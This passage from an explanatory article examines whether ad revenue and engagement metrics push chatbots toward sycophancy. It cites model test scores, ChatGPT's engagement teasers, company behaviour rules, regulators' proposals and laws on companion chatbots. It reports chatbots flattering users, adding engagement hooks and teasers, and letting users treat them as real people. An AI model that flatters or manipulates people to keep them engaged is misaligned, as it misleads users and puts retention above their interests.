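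Other measurements cover only the ads. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, found ads beside about 13% of more than 400,000 responses, with a low of 6.7% for questions about games. This variation could help researchers choose topics for a comparison, since any effect of ads on the answers should probably be larger on topics that attract more ads.

Huang and colleagues' scores for successive models are the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of behavior. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, broke 39.9% of the rules. After OpenAI began selling ads in February 2026, it released GPT-5.4 in March (34.5%), GPT-5.5 in April (27.2%) and GPT-6 Astra in September (19.2%). The rate for Claude Opus models from Anthropic, which hadn't started selling ads, fell more slowly, from 30.8% in February to 28.6% in September.

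That doesn't show that ads made ChatGPT better, because OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over its chatbot's effects on vulnerable people, and the researchers tested its models without ChatGPT's usual instructions. But if advertising created a strong pressure to flatter people, something else outweighed it in these models during the first seven months.

In March 2026, about a month after ads arrived in ChatGPT, users complained that it kept ending answers with teasers, which looked like a bid for engagement. OpenAI promised in its release notes to reduce phrases such as "you'll never believe," according to the news site Particle.news. The timing fits the view that ads reward longer conversations, but there's no evidence that OpenAI added the teasers for that reason.

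OpenAI's response also suggests that irritated users can limit this kind of design. Some said they had stopped using ChatGPT, and Data Phoenix reports that GPT-5.2's condescending tone had already led some subscribers to cancel. These reports are anecdotal, though, and people who enjoyed the teasers had no reason to complain. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people who read a single teaser were no more likely than others to say they would quit, but seeing one after every answer may have a different effect.

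### What the companies' own rules say

Companies can also limit engagement-seeking through rules that apply no matter how they earn money. Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how it wants Claude to behave, says Claude shouldn't flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance. It allows reliance that people would endorse on reflection. For example, Claude can write code for someone who just wants it to work, but should give a different kind of help to someone who wants to improve their own skills.

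OpenAI's August 2025 statement described how the company measures success rather than how ChatGPT should behave. It rejected time spent as a goal, but not regular return by users. The Model Spec, OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution, has included human agency and care among its five main values since October 2026. Agency is relevant to how much people rely on an assistant, since it can help them make a decision or make it for them.

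The rules Anthropic and OpenAI set for their models don't cover which metrics managers may use to choose between two versions of a model. Anthropic could train Claude not to seek engagement and still release whichever version brought more people back. OpenAI's statement doesn't rule this out either.

Written rules don't guarantee the behavior either. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the month after Anthropic published the constitution, and used engagement hooks in 36.3% of Huang and colleagues' relevant checks. Their definition is broad enough to include showing more warmth than the user's request calls for, so some of these replies may have been consistent with the constitution. But they also found that Claude Opus 5.5 was 16.3 percentage points more likely than Opus 4.7 to let users go on treating it as a real person, even though its overall score improved.

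The evidence on whether rules affect release decisions is mixed. OpenAI released the April 2025 update despite its rule against sycophancy. It then promised stricter checks, but the teasers still reached users, and OpenAI reduced them only after complaints. Better evidence that rules affect these decisions would be a documented case of a company dropping a version that raised return visits before releasing it.

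### Separating revenue from safety decisions

Three former US consumer-protection officials, Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, propose ways to make such rules binding (Georgetown Law, 2025). They want companies to separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety, name executives who are accountable for sycophancy, and publish who authorized each release. They also say executives' pay shouldn't reward sycophantic design that raises retention but reduces safety.

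They would also have companies:

- let independent auditors examine their models, with government agencies able to review the audits;
- check training data for rewards for agreement or flattery;
- publish how session length affects sycophancy;
- disclose whether they designed memory features to increase engagement or subscription revenue;
- notify users who received harmful sycophantic answers;
- recall a chatbot if they can't control its dangerous behavior.

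Most of these proposals would apply to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI or Meta, and the one on memory mentions subscription revenue. Nguyen, Meyer and Levine expect few companies to adopt the proposals voluntarily, because the changes may conflict with how the companies make money.

Separating revenue from safety would be harder than it sounds. A product team could say it was choosing the most useful version, without mentioning revenue, while measuring usefulness by how many people came back each day. OpenAI's decision in April 2025 looked much like this. To prevent it, the safety team would need its own measure of answer quality and the power to reject a version regardless of how many people came back.

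Georgetown Law also suggests asking how often safety reviews have overridden commercial priorities in the past year. The question is useful, but a low number could mean that the safety team is weak or that few releases were dangerous. Publishing test results for the rejected versions would make the number easier to interpret.

### What regulators can require

The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character.ai, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information, including how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. Anthropic didn't receive an order. OpenAI had no ads at the time, so the commission evidently considered engagement a concern even at companies without ads. The inquiry is a study, which can lead to enforcement but doesn't itself limit how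 companies design their chatbots.

Several laws already in force can apply to products funded entirely by subscriptions.

| Law | What it restricts or requires | Subscription products |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation (since February 2025) | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | Covered |
| New York's AI companion law (since November 2025) | Regular reminders that the companion isn't human, and a plan for responding to signs of self-harm | Covered if they count as AI companions |
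| California's Senate Bill 243 (since January 2026) | A plan for responding to suicidal users, and reminders to known minors to take a break at least every three hours | Covered if they count as companion chatbots |

The EU's ban is the broadest, but it would be hard to use against ordinary flattery. A regulator would have to show that the assistant manipulated or deceived people, changed their decisions, and was likely to cause significant harm. Telling someone that their weak business plan is brilliant might violate the ban if they then invested their savings in it, but praising a poem probably wouldn't.

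The two state laws apply regardless of how a company charges. They clearly cover apps such as Replika, which sell companionship. It is less certain that they cover a general assistant, because that depends on whether the assistant provides the kind of relationship the law describes.

Reminders to take a break also address long sessions, which companies charging a flat rate already have reason to discourage. They do little about an assistant that uses flattery to bring people back for ten minutes every day. An early version of California's bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Huang and colleagues cite other bills introduced in New York and Nebraska.

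The eight states suing OpenAI rely on general consumer protection laws, which prohibit unfair or deceptive conduct whether a company earns its money from ads or from monthly fees. A ruling against OpenAI could therefore also affect companies that have never sold ads.
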